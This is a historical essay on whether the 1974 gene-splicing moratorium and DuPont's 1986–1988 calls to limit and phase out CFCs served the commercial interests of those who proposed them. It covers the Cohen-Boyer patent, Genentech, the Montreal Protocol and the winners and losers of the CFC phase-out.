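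On 10 February, two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on his talks with the university's biochemists. They were worried about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". At a discussion in Berg's office they considered dropping the application, continuing with it, or giving the invention to the Research Corporation, an outside body that managed university patents. Stanford's lawyer said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

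The historian Matthew Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" when he found out. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), he argues that if the news had come out, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way to get rich quick. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarizes another essay by Cobb, adds that participants might have thought the organisers wanted any safety rules that would end the pause and let the inventors profit.

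In *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (Berg, 2000), also based on interviews from 1997, Berg said that he first heard of commercial discussions when Boyer was forming Genentech, in 1976. He may have meant only companies, but if he also meant patents, the letters of early 1975 show that he misremembered.

Berg had no share in the patent and disliked it, so he was not protecting his own money. He was probably right that the news would have diverted the meeting from safety. But the participants were entitled to know that two of the people discussing the rules had a possible financial interest in them. Some did find out, and Robert Helling, another co-author, asked Cohen about the application during the conference, but Cohen refused to talk about it. Rolling Stone's account of the meeting compared one man to a newly arrested mobster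 hiding behind his hat, and Cohen later admitted he was that man.

The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, thinks the organisers had to keep industrial, military and medical uses off the agenda because the meeting was meant to support a decision already made in favour of voluntary controls under the NIH. The patent cannot fully explain that narrow agenda, since Stanford had no stake in weapons or the genetic engineering of humans.

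### Who objected, and who counted as an inventor

One of Berg's two complaints was about conflict of interest. He told Reimers that outsiders might think Stanford was securing its own property while others held back their research. He was also upset that the application took no account of earlier work by his own group, especially by Janet Mertz. Some of Stanford's biochemists felt that the invention rested largely on their department's work and that the department should have received part of the royalties. When an interviewer raised this, Reimers answered that Berg and Arthur Kornberg, the department's other Nobel laureate, had prizes worth far more than money.

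Joshua Lederberg, the head of Stanford's genetics department, does not seem to have objected. In a university press release in May 1974, he said that copying animal genes in bacteria might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics.

The dispute over credit arose partly because a scientific paper lists everyone who contributed, while a patent names only those who thought of the invention. As Reimers put it, somebody can do all the work and still not be an inventor. Helling, who had done experiments for the first paper, wrote that even a narrow list should include himself, Morrow, Mertz and Ronald Davis as well as Cohen and Boyer. He also pointed out that Boyer had been in Europe during the last experiments. The University of Michigan, where Helling worked, took up his case, but the patent attorney and the Patent Office decided that he had only carried out other people's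 ideas.

Yi argues that the biologists' caution influenced this outcome. If Mertz had not destroyed her spliced molecules, she might have been the first to show that bacteria could copy them. Reimers told Berg that he would gladly have applied for a patent on the Berg group's work if the group had disclosed something usable.

The relevant caution was the private decision in Berg's laboratory in 1971. The public moratorium of 1974 came too late to affect who invented the method, because all three papers behind the patent had already appeared. Even without the 1971 decision, Mertz might not have succeeded. Berg pointed out that the first molecule his laboratory made could not have copied itself in *E. coli*, because the foreign DNA interrupted a gene that the plasmid needed. He thought they could have solved this if copying had been their aim.

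### Genentech and the race for insulin

Boyer was thinking about making human insulin by gene splicing as early as 1974. In April 1976 he founded Genentech with Swanson, a young venture capitalist. The company had no laboratory at first, so its scientists worked in Boyer's at the University of California, San Francisco. Berg defended Boyer's right to go into business but thought this use of a university laboratory was quite improper.

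The NIH guidelines bound only laboratories with public funding, so a company that used its own money and building could legally ignore them. In 1977 a coalition of critics argued that commercial pressure would make the rules ineffective. But companies could not always avoid the rules, since many depended on university scientists, and Genentech was working inside a university.

Under the guidelines, researchers could splice natural human genes into bacteria only in one of the few P4 laboratories. Boyer got round this early in 1977 by arranging for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from its chemical parts. The strict rules were aimed at unknown fragments that might come along with natural DNA, and an artificial gene had none. In September 1978 the scientists used the artificial gene to make human insulin in bacteria,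 and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

Genentech's rivals did worse. Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to work in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Howard Goodman's group in San Francisco got into trouble over the rat insulin gene because one of its researchers used a plasmid in January 1977 that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February but went on studying the bacteria for a while before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

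Riggs later said that the controversy influenced the change of plan, and Yi thinks somebody else might have won the race without Asilomar. This resembles raising rivals' costs, since the rules hurt Genentech's competitors more than Genentech. But the P4 requirement applied to Boyer too, and he gained because he avoided it. Nobody writing a letter in the spring of 1974 could have foreseen that it would lead to a rule favouring artificial genes.

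### What the patent earned

Swanson asked Reimers for an exclusive licence to make all proteins by gene splicing. Reimers refused because he wanted every company to be able to use the method, and he set the fees low enough that paying them would cost less than going to court. The early licences charged half a percent on sales of finished products.

Bera counts 468 licensed companies, 2,442 products and more than $35 billion in sales. By the end of 2001 the two universities had received $255 million, less than one percent of those sales. The US government's genome institute gives lower figures (more than 200 licensees and more than $100 million), but both sets of numbers can be true. Reimers did not think the licences made the industry grow, and compared them to a tax on something companies would have done anyway.

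Stanford had also promised that the patent would make gene splicing safer. At a meeting at MIT in June 1976, someone asked whether anyone was patenting the technique, and Cohen had to explain that Stanford was. He said the university would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines. But the NIH did not want to police industry, so Stanford weakened the requirement until it asked companies only to make an effort to comply. It also came too late to do much, because Stanford could not sell licences before the patent was granted, and by the summer of 1981 the NIH was exempting most of the work from its guidelines.

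### Did the warning pay?

Three kinds of evidence would support the suspicion that the signers called for the pause for profit. The first is a document from before July 1974 in which a signer connects the pause with a patent or a company. Yi, who used Stanford's licensing files and Cohen's papers, reports none. The second is a sign that the people who stood to gain shaped the warning. Berg recalled that Cohen and Boyer were not at the meeting where it was drafted and asked to add their names when he brought the outline back to California. If he remembered correctly, they probably asked before Reimers had suggested a patent. The third is a pause designed to stop competitors while the signers carried on, but this pause covered work close to Cohen's own.

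The suspicion is better founded for the years after 1974. By the time the letter came out, Cohen had already reported the invention to Stanford. He later campaigned against laws on gene splicing while he had an interest in a patent on it and was advising Cetus, a biotechnology company. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who worked on the safety problem, told an NIH hearing that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the guidelines, and suggested consulting a wider group.

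Boyer made the most money of the letter's eleven signers, through Genentech. According to Reimers, Boyer gave his patent royalties to his university. Cohen waived his at first, but Reimers believed he began to accept them in about 1983 or 1984. So the assurance Stanford's lawyer had given before Asilomar turned out to be wrong, at least about Cohen. The other nine signers had no share in the patent, including Davis, whose discovery with Mertz had made the method possible.

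Berg also profited, but later. In a 1978 interview he said he had turned down at least four or five companies because he thought it would be wrong to work for one while travelling round the country to defend the research. David Baltimore, another signer, asked him to join commercial ventures and argued that he could do more to keep the industry ethical from the inside. In 1980 Berg agreed to found DNAX with his Stanford colleagues Kornberg and Charles Yanofsky and the businessman Alejandro Zaffaroni. The drug company Schering-Plough soon bought it. Reimers guessed from the sale price that Berg and Kornberg had each made much more from the sale than Cohen had received by then. The warning seems to have delayed Berg's entry into business, and it's hard to see that it made his shares worth more.

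The warning also put the patent at risk. In 1976 Stanford offered to let the government decide what should happen to the application, and officials considered abandoning it before they let Stanford continue. *Making Dollars out of DNA* (Hughes, 2001) counts the safety controversy among the things that shaped the patenting process. Companies had good reason to be interested in gene splicing without any warning, since the newspaper report that led to the patent application was entirely about its benefits.

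The warning may have helped Berg mostly through his reputation. He won a Nobel Prize in 1980 but Cohen and Boyer did not, and Reimers wondered whether the patent had counted against them. Shortly after the letter came out, Berg had given a public lecture in Sweden, which the king attended. Berg did not think such things would influence the committee that examined the science, but he thought admiration for his stand might have swayed some members in the final vote.

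## Why did DuPont stop defending CFCs and call for limits?

Unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing before anyone had evidence of harm, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, spent twelve years asking for more evidence. In September 1986 it changed its position and asked governments to limit CFCs worldwide, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making them. The company cited science both times, but many people suspected that it had found something more profitable to sell.

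### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chemists at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and refrigerator makers used them as coolants. They don't burn, they aren't poisonous, they cost little to make and they hardly react with anything, so manufacturers found many other uses for them. But their stability became a problem because it kept them in the air. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had built a device that could detect tiny traces of the gases, found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still there.

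Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas would go and published their answer in June 1974. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine atoms, which set off two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

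ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. A free oxygen atom then takes the captured one away, and the chlorine can react with more ozone. Chemists thought a single chlorine atom could destroy about a thousand ozone molecules before forming a less reactive compound, according to Lubkin's article *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* in the October 1975 issue of Physics Today.

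Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Rowland predicted that if CFC releases continued at the 1972 rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone. CFCs rise so slowly that ozone would keep falling for ten years or more after the last CFC factory closed, and some of the effect would last for a century. In July 1975 a panel of the national academies warned that by the time anyone could measure a loss, it would be too late to avoid a worse one.

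### The promise of 1975

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. It had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. DuPont officials gave their time to the study. About half the output of the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, went into spray cans.

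On 30 June 1975, DuPont ran an almost full-page advertisement in the New York Times. The company wrote that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It added that no experiment had yet shown such an effect, and that nothing significant would happen during the three years scientists needed to find out. DuPont had made a similar promise in 1974, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019), an article in Business History Review.

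The promise committed DuPont to little at the time, because the company could decide for itself what counted as reputable. Elsewhere it sounded less open-minded. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, quotes a July 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". A DuPont spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

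Like the tobacco companies, the CFC producers offered money for research, but their scientists tested the theory directly by trying to measure chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. Nineteen producers set up a programme under a DuPont employee and expected to commit $1 million or so by the end of 1975, when the federal government was spending about $14 million a year on the same question. The American chemical industry was still funding research that could hurt its business in 1985, when the British government, which opposed controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had discovered the ozone hole and the American manufacturers' association paid instead. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator on ozone, recalls in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the companies hoped controls would prove unnecessary but wanted to settle the matter either way.

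### What Johnson Wax did instead

In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans rather than wait for the three years of research. Other consumer companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

Johnson Wax gave up much less than DuPont would have, because it bought CFCs rather than selling them and could use another propellant or a pump. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), an economist's study of research on CFC substitutes, describes such moves as costing practically nothing. Johnson Wax also had more to fear from worried shoppers, because it sold household products such as furniture polish, while DuPont sold CFCs in bulk to factories.

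The US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most European governments did not. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling to aerosol makers. DuPont could now make more CFCs than it could sell, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for over ten years. People at the company concluded that the public had panicked before the science justified it and that a ban in one country had mainly helped foreign competitors.

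### The alliance and the abandoned research

DuPont began looking for substitutes in the 1970s. The obvious candidates were chemicals similar to CFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen as well as chlorine, and most of an HCFC breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone. DuPont identified one of them, HFC-134a, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

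According to Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop (Grist, 2011). He thinks the company wanted people to hear that replacing CFCs would be very hard. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond aerosols. After Ronald Reagan won the presidential election, the threat of regulation receded, and DuPont and the other producers stopped most of their research on substitutes within about a year. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) says DuPont had spent $15 million, while *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives some $70 million.

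Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". That was true as long as customers could still buy CFCs, and DuPont was helping to keep CFCs on the market. In 1980 it had led the organising of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of CFC producers and businesses that used CFCs. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island remembered "a parade of CFC users" warning him what he was about to do to their refrigeration companies.

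The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. The low figure assumed that production would not grow, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told meetings that the CFC market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong, but output was in fact rising by roughly 7 percent a year. DuPont later said it had not known this until 1986. That is hard to believe, because the company had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production, though Linden quotes one of its managers as saying that the figures for 1980 to 1983 did look flat when smoothed out.

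### The ozone hole and the review of June 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in September and October had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s, which nobody had predicted. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. Scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but newspapers and politicians found a "hole" much easier to understand than a percentage in a computer model.

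The EPA was also becoming more active, and in March 1986 its officials confronted the industry with three studies showing that CFC production would grow unless governments restricted it. They also said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence for the company. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a recent international assessment, and this time included growing production. In almost every case the models showed a significant loss of ozone. Steed and McFarland concluded that producers should hold output at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

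Once DuPont's scientists accepted the growth in CFC use that Cicerone and the EPA had been pointing to, the older theory of ozone depletion was enough to convince them, without the ozone hole.

### What DuPont said in September 1986

DuPont let the Alliance announce first that it would accept international limits. The company then published its own position in a statement by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division, who sent it out with a letter dated 26 September.

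DuPont admitted that CFC use was growing again and had returned to its mid-1970s level. All the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. Glas also mentioned that CFCs might warm the climate. He concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" while research continued.

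In the 1970s DuPont had said that scientists knew too little to justify regulation. Glas now said that this uncertainty would last for many years, and gave that as a reason for limits. The main change was in how long the company thought it could wait for better evidence.

Glas wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no lasting change in the world's ozone over twenty years. He did not mention the hole over Antarctica, though British scientists had reported it more than a year earlier. The editor of Environmental Conservation, which printed the statement, added a footnote referring readers to an article by Rowland and a statement from an American ozone expedition. However, Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, an environmental newsletter from that December, reported that a DuPont spokesman did give the Antarctic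 losses as a reason for the change.

Glas asked governments to agree on worldwide limits under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty that committed its members to protecting ozone but required no cuts. He also asked the EPA to negotiate any American rules with a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and government agencies, and to keep those rules consistent with the international ones. If Washington agreed, it could not again restrict American producers while their European competitors carried on. Glas asked only for a limit, which at that point meant roughly a freeze. He did not ask for a cut or mention the 1975 promise to stop.

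He wrote that DuPont could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years, half the time the company had suggested in 1979, but that neither the market nor regulators had given anyone a reason to make them. He did not mention that DuPont had almost stopped its own research.

### The Montreal Protocol

Formal talks on limits began in December 1986. The European Community was the main opponent. Benedick says its position rested largely on what a few chemical companies had told it, and during the talks the Americans came across an official Community instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead. In Washington, some members of the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The idea met with ridicule, and Reagan personally chose strong controls.

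Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and to restrict CFC trade with countries that did not join. The negotiators still had no proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole or that ozone was thinning elsewhere.

Accounts differ on how willingly DuPont accepted the treaty. Benedick recalls that American industry stayed out of the campaign within the administration against the treaty, then fully endorsed the president's position. Parson says that DuPont and the other American producers "screamed bloody murder" throughout the talks, because they had offered to accept a freeze, were getting a 50 percent cut, and felt punished for a good deed. Both may be right, since a company can object to the size of a cut and still prefer it to the alternative. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years to make the change, while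 the EPA wanted it done in ten. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the company accepted the treaty because a compromise binding everyone was better for it than a stricter American law.

### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March. He wrote that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

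On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists brought together by NASA and other agencies, reported on a new analysis of all the existing ozone measurements. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. The panel also attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and related chemicals. DuPont's McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so he probably had some idea of the findings when Heckert wrote his letter, though he may not have been free to tell his chairman.

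After the report came out, McFarland and Steed told the head of the Freon division that CFC production would have to end almost completely if ozone was to recover. Senior managers agreed within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It gave no timetable at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, though it later aimed for 2000. The substitutes were not ready. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, Steed said that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals and that there "aren't any guarantees" for HFC-134a.

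Maxwell and Briscoe play down this decision because they think DuPont had already chosen its course in 1986, whereas Parson writes that the company "reacted in panic". The refusal of 4 March supports Parson, since DuPont's chairman would hardly have rejected a phase-out in writing to three senators if he had known one was coming. DuPont may well have planned to leave the business eventually, but the panel's report seems to have made it decide to do so sooner.

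### Did DuPont already have a replacement?

In 1988 the head of the Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there" (in weight). In Dialogue Earth, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. cites this remark, the 1980 patent and more than twenty later patent applications to argue that DuPont backed regulation largely because it had substitutes to sell. In *lost in ozone again* (2011), Pielke quotes an unnamed former lawyer for an auto-parts trade association, who remembered that the car industry knew in 1987 that substitutes existed but would cost more and work slightly less well.

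Parson thinks the advances that made substitutes usable all came after the treaty and because of it. He traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. That is almost certainly the article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner that the 1997 study lists in its references. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe wrote only that DuPont had made limited progress on substitutes and that European producers had feared a breakthrough.

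Dugoua tested the idea by counting American patents that mentioned any of fourteen possible substitutes. She found few before 1987, with no upward trend. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty created a market, they should have filed a burst of patents right after it. Instead, the numbers rose gradually and became clearly higher only in 1989. Her figures combine all companies, so they might not show a few patents that DuPont had held back, but they make a secret, finished product unlikely.

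Pielke and Parson disagree less than their tone suggests. DuPont knew which chemicals to work on and had a patented method for making the most important one, but it did not know whether that chemical was safe or whether a factory could make it cheaply. In 1986 it had a head start that only regulation could make valuable.

### Why 1986?

Several of the conditions that may explain DuPont's change of mind had existed for years. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s because DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and DuPont expected better margins on them because few competitors could make them. Buyers would accept the price, since the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. These conditions gave DuPont less reason to fight for CFCs, but it had fought for them in 1980, when profits were already poor.

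Expired patents may have kept CFC prices low, but they explain the timing even less well. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new chemicals would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. They had an interest in saying so, but CFCs date from around 1930 and American patents then lasted seventeen years, so the original ones had run out long before 1986.

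By 1986, Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, both believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen how rules in one country could hurt its market, and it would support the treaty only if assured that Europeans would gain no advantage from it. This explains why the company asked for worldwide limits and did so before the talks began, when it could still influence them.

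The science probably mattered too, more in 1988 than in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September 1988. DuPont had announced its own six months earlier. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had reviewed the commercial case two years earlier. Its managers also knew that the panel's report would soon bring tighter rules. The vice-president for external affairs urged his colleagues to announce first so that DuPont, not a competitor, would get most of the credit.

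### Who believed DuPont?

European producers were the most suspicious. In 1986 they feared that DuPont had found a substitute and wanted to use the treaty against them. They would accept a limit only if it left room for some growth. In 1988 ICI's Mike Harris said the phase-out was no great change, because everyone had known for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

The American companies that used CFCs worried about supplies. They had lobbied alongside DuPont for years, but it had announced without them that it would stop selling CFCs, which their existing equipment needed. The makers of refrigerators and car air conditioners wanted a slow change and a guarantee that there would be enough of the replacements.

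Many environmentalists praised DuPont in 1988. A reader who wrote to the Los Angeles Times that April was "torn between admiration for its unilateral action" and the question of why it had taken so long. Greenpeace later accused the company of deliberately planning to deny the problem, delay controls and then dominate the market for replacements. DuPont showed less foresight than such a plan would have needed, since it stopped its research on replacements for about five years.

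Regulators and government scientists disagreed about DuPont. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called the phase-out an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes were on their way, and in 1990 the agency gave DuPont an award for protecting the ozone layer. Robert Watson, an influential atmospheric scientist at NASA, believed the company in the early 1980s when it said the market had stopped growing, and so saw less need for new rules. In 1993 he told Linden, "we now know that they were stating lies."

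## Who gained and who lost when CFCs were phased out?

DuPont expected to sell much less once CFCs were gone, but to earn more from what it sold. It was only partly right. Many customers found ways to do without its chemicals, and within three years of the Montreal Protocol governments had begun to restrict the replacements for CFCs too.

### How a limit on production can raise profits

The treaty limited how much CFC a country could make and use, and left the price to the market. When supply shrinks and people still need a product, they bid up the price, so the producer earns more on each kilogram even though it costs no more to make. Suppose the price of a CFC doubles from $1.50 a kilogram to $3. A company with a permit to sell 10 million kilograms a year would take in an extra $15 million a year. The US government gave such permits to CFC producers and importers, the DuPont scientist McFarland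 (2007) told a congressional committee in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*.

Higher CFC prices also created a market for substitutes, which the industry expected to sell at five to ten times the old price of CFCs. Few firms could make them because, as Maxwell and Briscoe write, each substitute needed complicated processes and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. The big producers also planned to specialise in different substitutes, which would limit competition further.

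The cost to the public was small. In the late 1980s CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Suppose a refrigerator cost $600 and contained one kilogram of CFCs, counting both the coolant and the gas in the foam insulation. At $1.50 a kilogram, the CFCs would make up 0.25 percent of the price. A substitute at five to ten times that price would cost $7.50 to $15, raising the refrigerator's price by $6 to $13.50, or about 1 to 2 percent. The chemical company would take in five to ten times as much for each refrigerator. Even at the lower price, it could lose four-fifths of its sales by weight and still have the same revenue.

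The substitutes cost more to make than CFCs, so revenue alone does not show producers' profits. In 1987, experts working for the EPA estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. If both estimates were right, producers could expect a good margin in most cases.

### Where the customers went

DuPont had planned for some losses. It assumed that foreign makers of spray cans would give up CFCs, as American ones had, and that repairers would recycle the coolant in old equipment. But demand for the two commonest CFCs fell faster than it had expected, and some of the industries it was counting on left for good. Falkner, who studied the industries that bought CFCs, found large differences between them:

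| Use | What most firms switched to | Did the chemical firms keep the business? |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans in Europe | Hydrocarbons, such as butane | No |
| Cleaning of electronic circuits | Water-based or plant-based cleaners, or processes that need no cleaning | No |
| Household refrigerators in Germany | Hydrocarbons | Mostly no |
| Household refrigerators in the US | HFC coolant and HCFC foam | Yes |
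| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a | Yes |
| Large commercial refrigeration | HCFCs and HFCs | Yes |

Losing the electronics industry as a customer hurt DuPont most, because the solvent it bought, CFC-113, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. At first the industry called the solvent essential, and the US military, the largest buyer of electronics, required its use. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural materials could replace it. Other companies changed their soldering so that circuit boards did not need cleaning at all. Engineers at Ford's São Paulo factory had helped inspire this change with a less corrosive flux made from local plants. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

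DuPont had reason to think that electronics firms would pay more for a replacement solvent, because solvent was a tiny part of the cost of a computer, as coolant was of a refrigerator. But electronics firms were used to changing their processes and had few ties to the chemical industry. Maxwell and Briscoe quote an environmental manager at one firm who explained why it had not waited for DuPont: "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." Refrigerator makers, by contrast, worked closely with their suppliers and mostly took the replacements they were offered.

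In 1992 Greenpeace, which had campaigned against HFCs, agreed with DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Germany's large manufacturers campaigned against the idea, then adopted it when customers wanted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. This badly hurt the chemical company Hoechst, which had been expanding its HFC production. American safety rules effectively kept these refrigerators out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a and had no reason to switch.

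The owners of older equipment also lost. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when carmakers were only starting to introduce CFC-free systems. The carmakers lobbied the government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out but now had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15 percent of their former uses. In the rest, people switched to other technologies, reduced leaks or gave up the product. Several of these researchers worked on the treaty and may be inclined to judge it favorably, but their estimate agrees with what Falkner found industry by industry.

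### The windfall tax and the limits on HCFCs

Environmental groups saw that the cap would let producers charge more for the CFCs they were still allowed to make, and they persuaded Congress to tax CFCs from 1990. The tax took some of the extra revenue that DuPont and its competitors would otherwise have earned. Maxwell and Briscoe list it among the measures that worked against DuPont, which is true of the company's CFC sales. But the tax also narrowed the price gap between CFCs and the substitutes, so it probably helped DuPont sell its substitutes and helped other firms sell water-based cleaners.

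The limits on HCFCs did more damage. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with these chemicals. It told Congress in 1990 that industry could not do without them in the near term, and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs that year anyway and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

Producers did better internationally. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 but set only a voluntary deadline of 2040 for HCFCs. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and made the limits on HCFCs binding, with some uses allowed until 2030. DuPont and the French producer Atochem had lobbied for the long deadline. In 1995, governments moved the main HCFC deadline to 2020 but allowed ten more years for servicing old equipment.

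By then Europe and America had nearly swapped roles. Britain's ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem had also built up HCFC production. European governments, apart from France, began to call for an early end to HCFCs, which would have cost DuPont more than ICI. This looks like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, although HCFCs did harm the ozone layer.

### Small producers and developing countries

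Maxwell and Briscoe call the large chemical companies joint winners and name small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers. A small firm could make CFCs, a simple bulk product, but could not afford the research and new plants needed to make substitutes. At the London meeting, developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and they wanted access to the new technology. The industrialised countries promised to make access easier but rejected any obligation to license the technology, which protected DuPont's position. They also set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of changing over.

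Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs, which gave their producers more time but also kept a market open for old products. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* accuses the company of dumping obsolete technology there and cites a 1992 advertisement in which the company promised to stop selling CFCs only in "the US and other developed countries". Some dumping certainly happened in Vietnam, where an industry group found that European and Japanese companies were sending old CFC equipment that other countries had phased out. The group organised a pledge by multinational companies not to make Vietnam more dependent on such chemicals.

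The disadvantage did not last everywhere. By 2007, according to McFarland, companies in developing countries were making the alternatives both for export and for their own markets. Some HCFC-22 producers had also found an unexpected source of income in HFC-23, a by-product that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries that were already running by 2001 could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to firms in richer countries. The credits were worth more than the HCFC-22. McFarland warned that if newer Chinese factories could also claim credits, companies might build plants mainly for the by-product.

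It is harder to say how much the large companies gained. Falkner calls the treaty a second-best outcome for them, because they had fought regulation for more than ten years and lost a profitable niche. He compares it with a world without regulation, while Maxwell and Briscoe compare it with what DuPont could expect from a CFC business that was already doing badly. Neither study gives the profits from the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company as a whole could manage whether it gained or lost from the treaty.

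### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and people used more of them as other chemicals were phased out. In February 2006 DuPont announced that it had found replacements for the HFC-134a in car air conditioners that had about 3 percent of its warming effect. The European Union had already decided to phase HFC-134a out of new car models from 2011.

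In May 2007 McFarland asked Congress to support a faster phase-out of HCFCs and suggested a cap on HFCs based on how much they warm the climate. He also described the new chemicals DuPont hoped to sell. In 1990 DuPont had told Congress that HCFCs were indispensable. Its position changed along with its products, but by 2007 there were also alternatives for nearly every use. The commercial motive is easier to document here than in 1986, when DuPont had no replacement ready for sale.

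McFarland also co-wrote a 2007 paper estimating how much the Montreal Protocol had done for the climate. Governments brought forward the deadlines for phasing out HCFCs that year, partly because of the paper. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, governments amended the treaty to cut HFCs as well, although HFCs hardly affect ozone.

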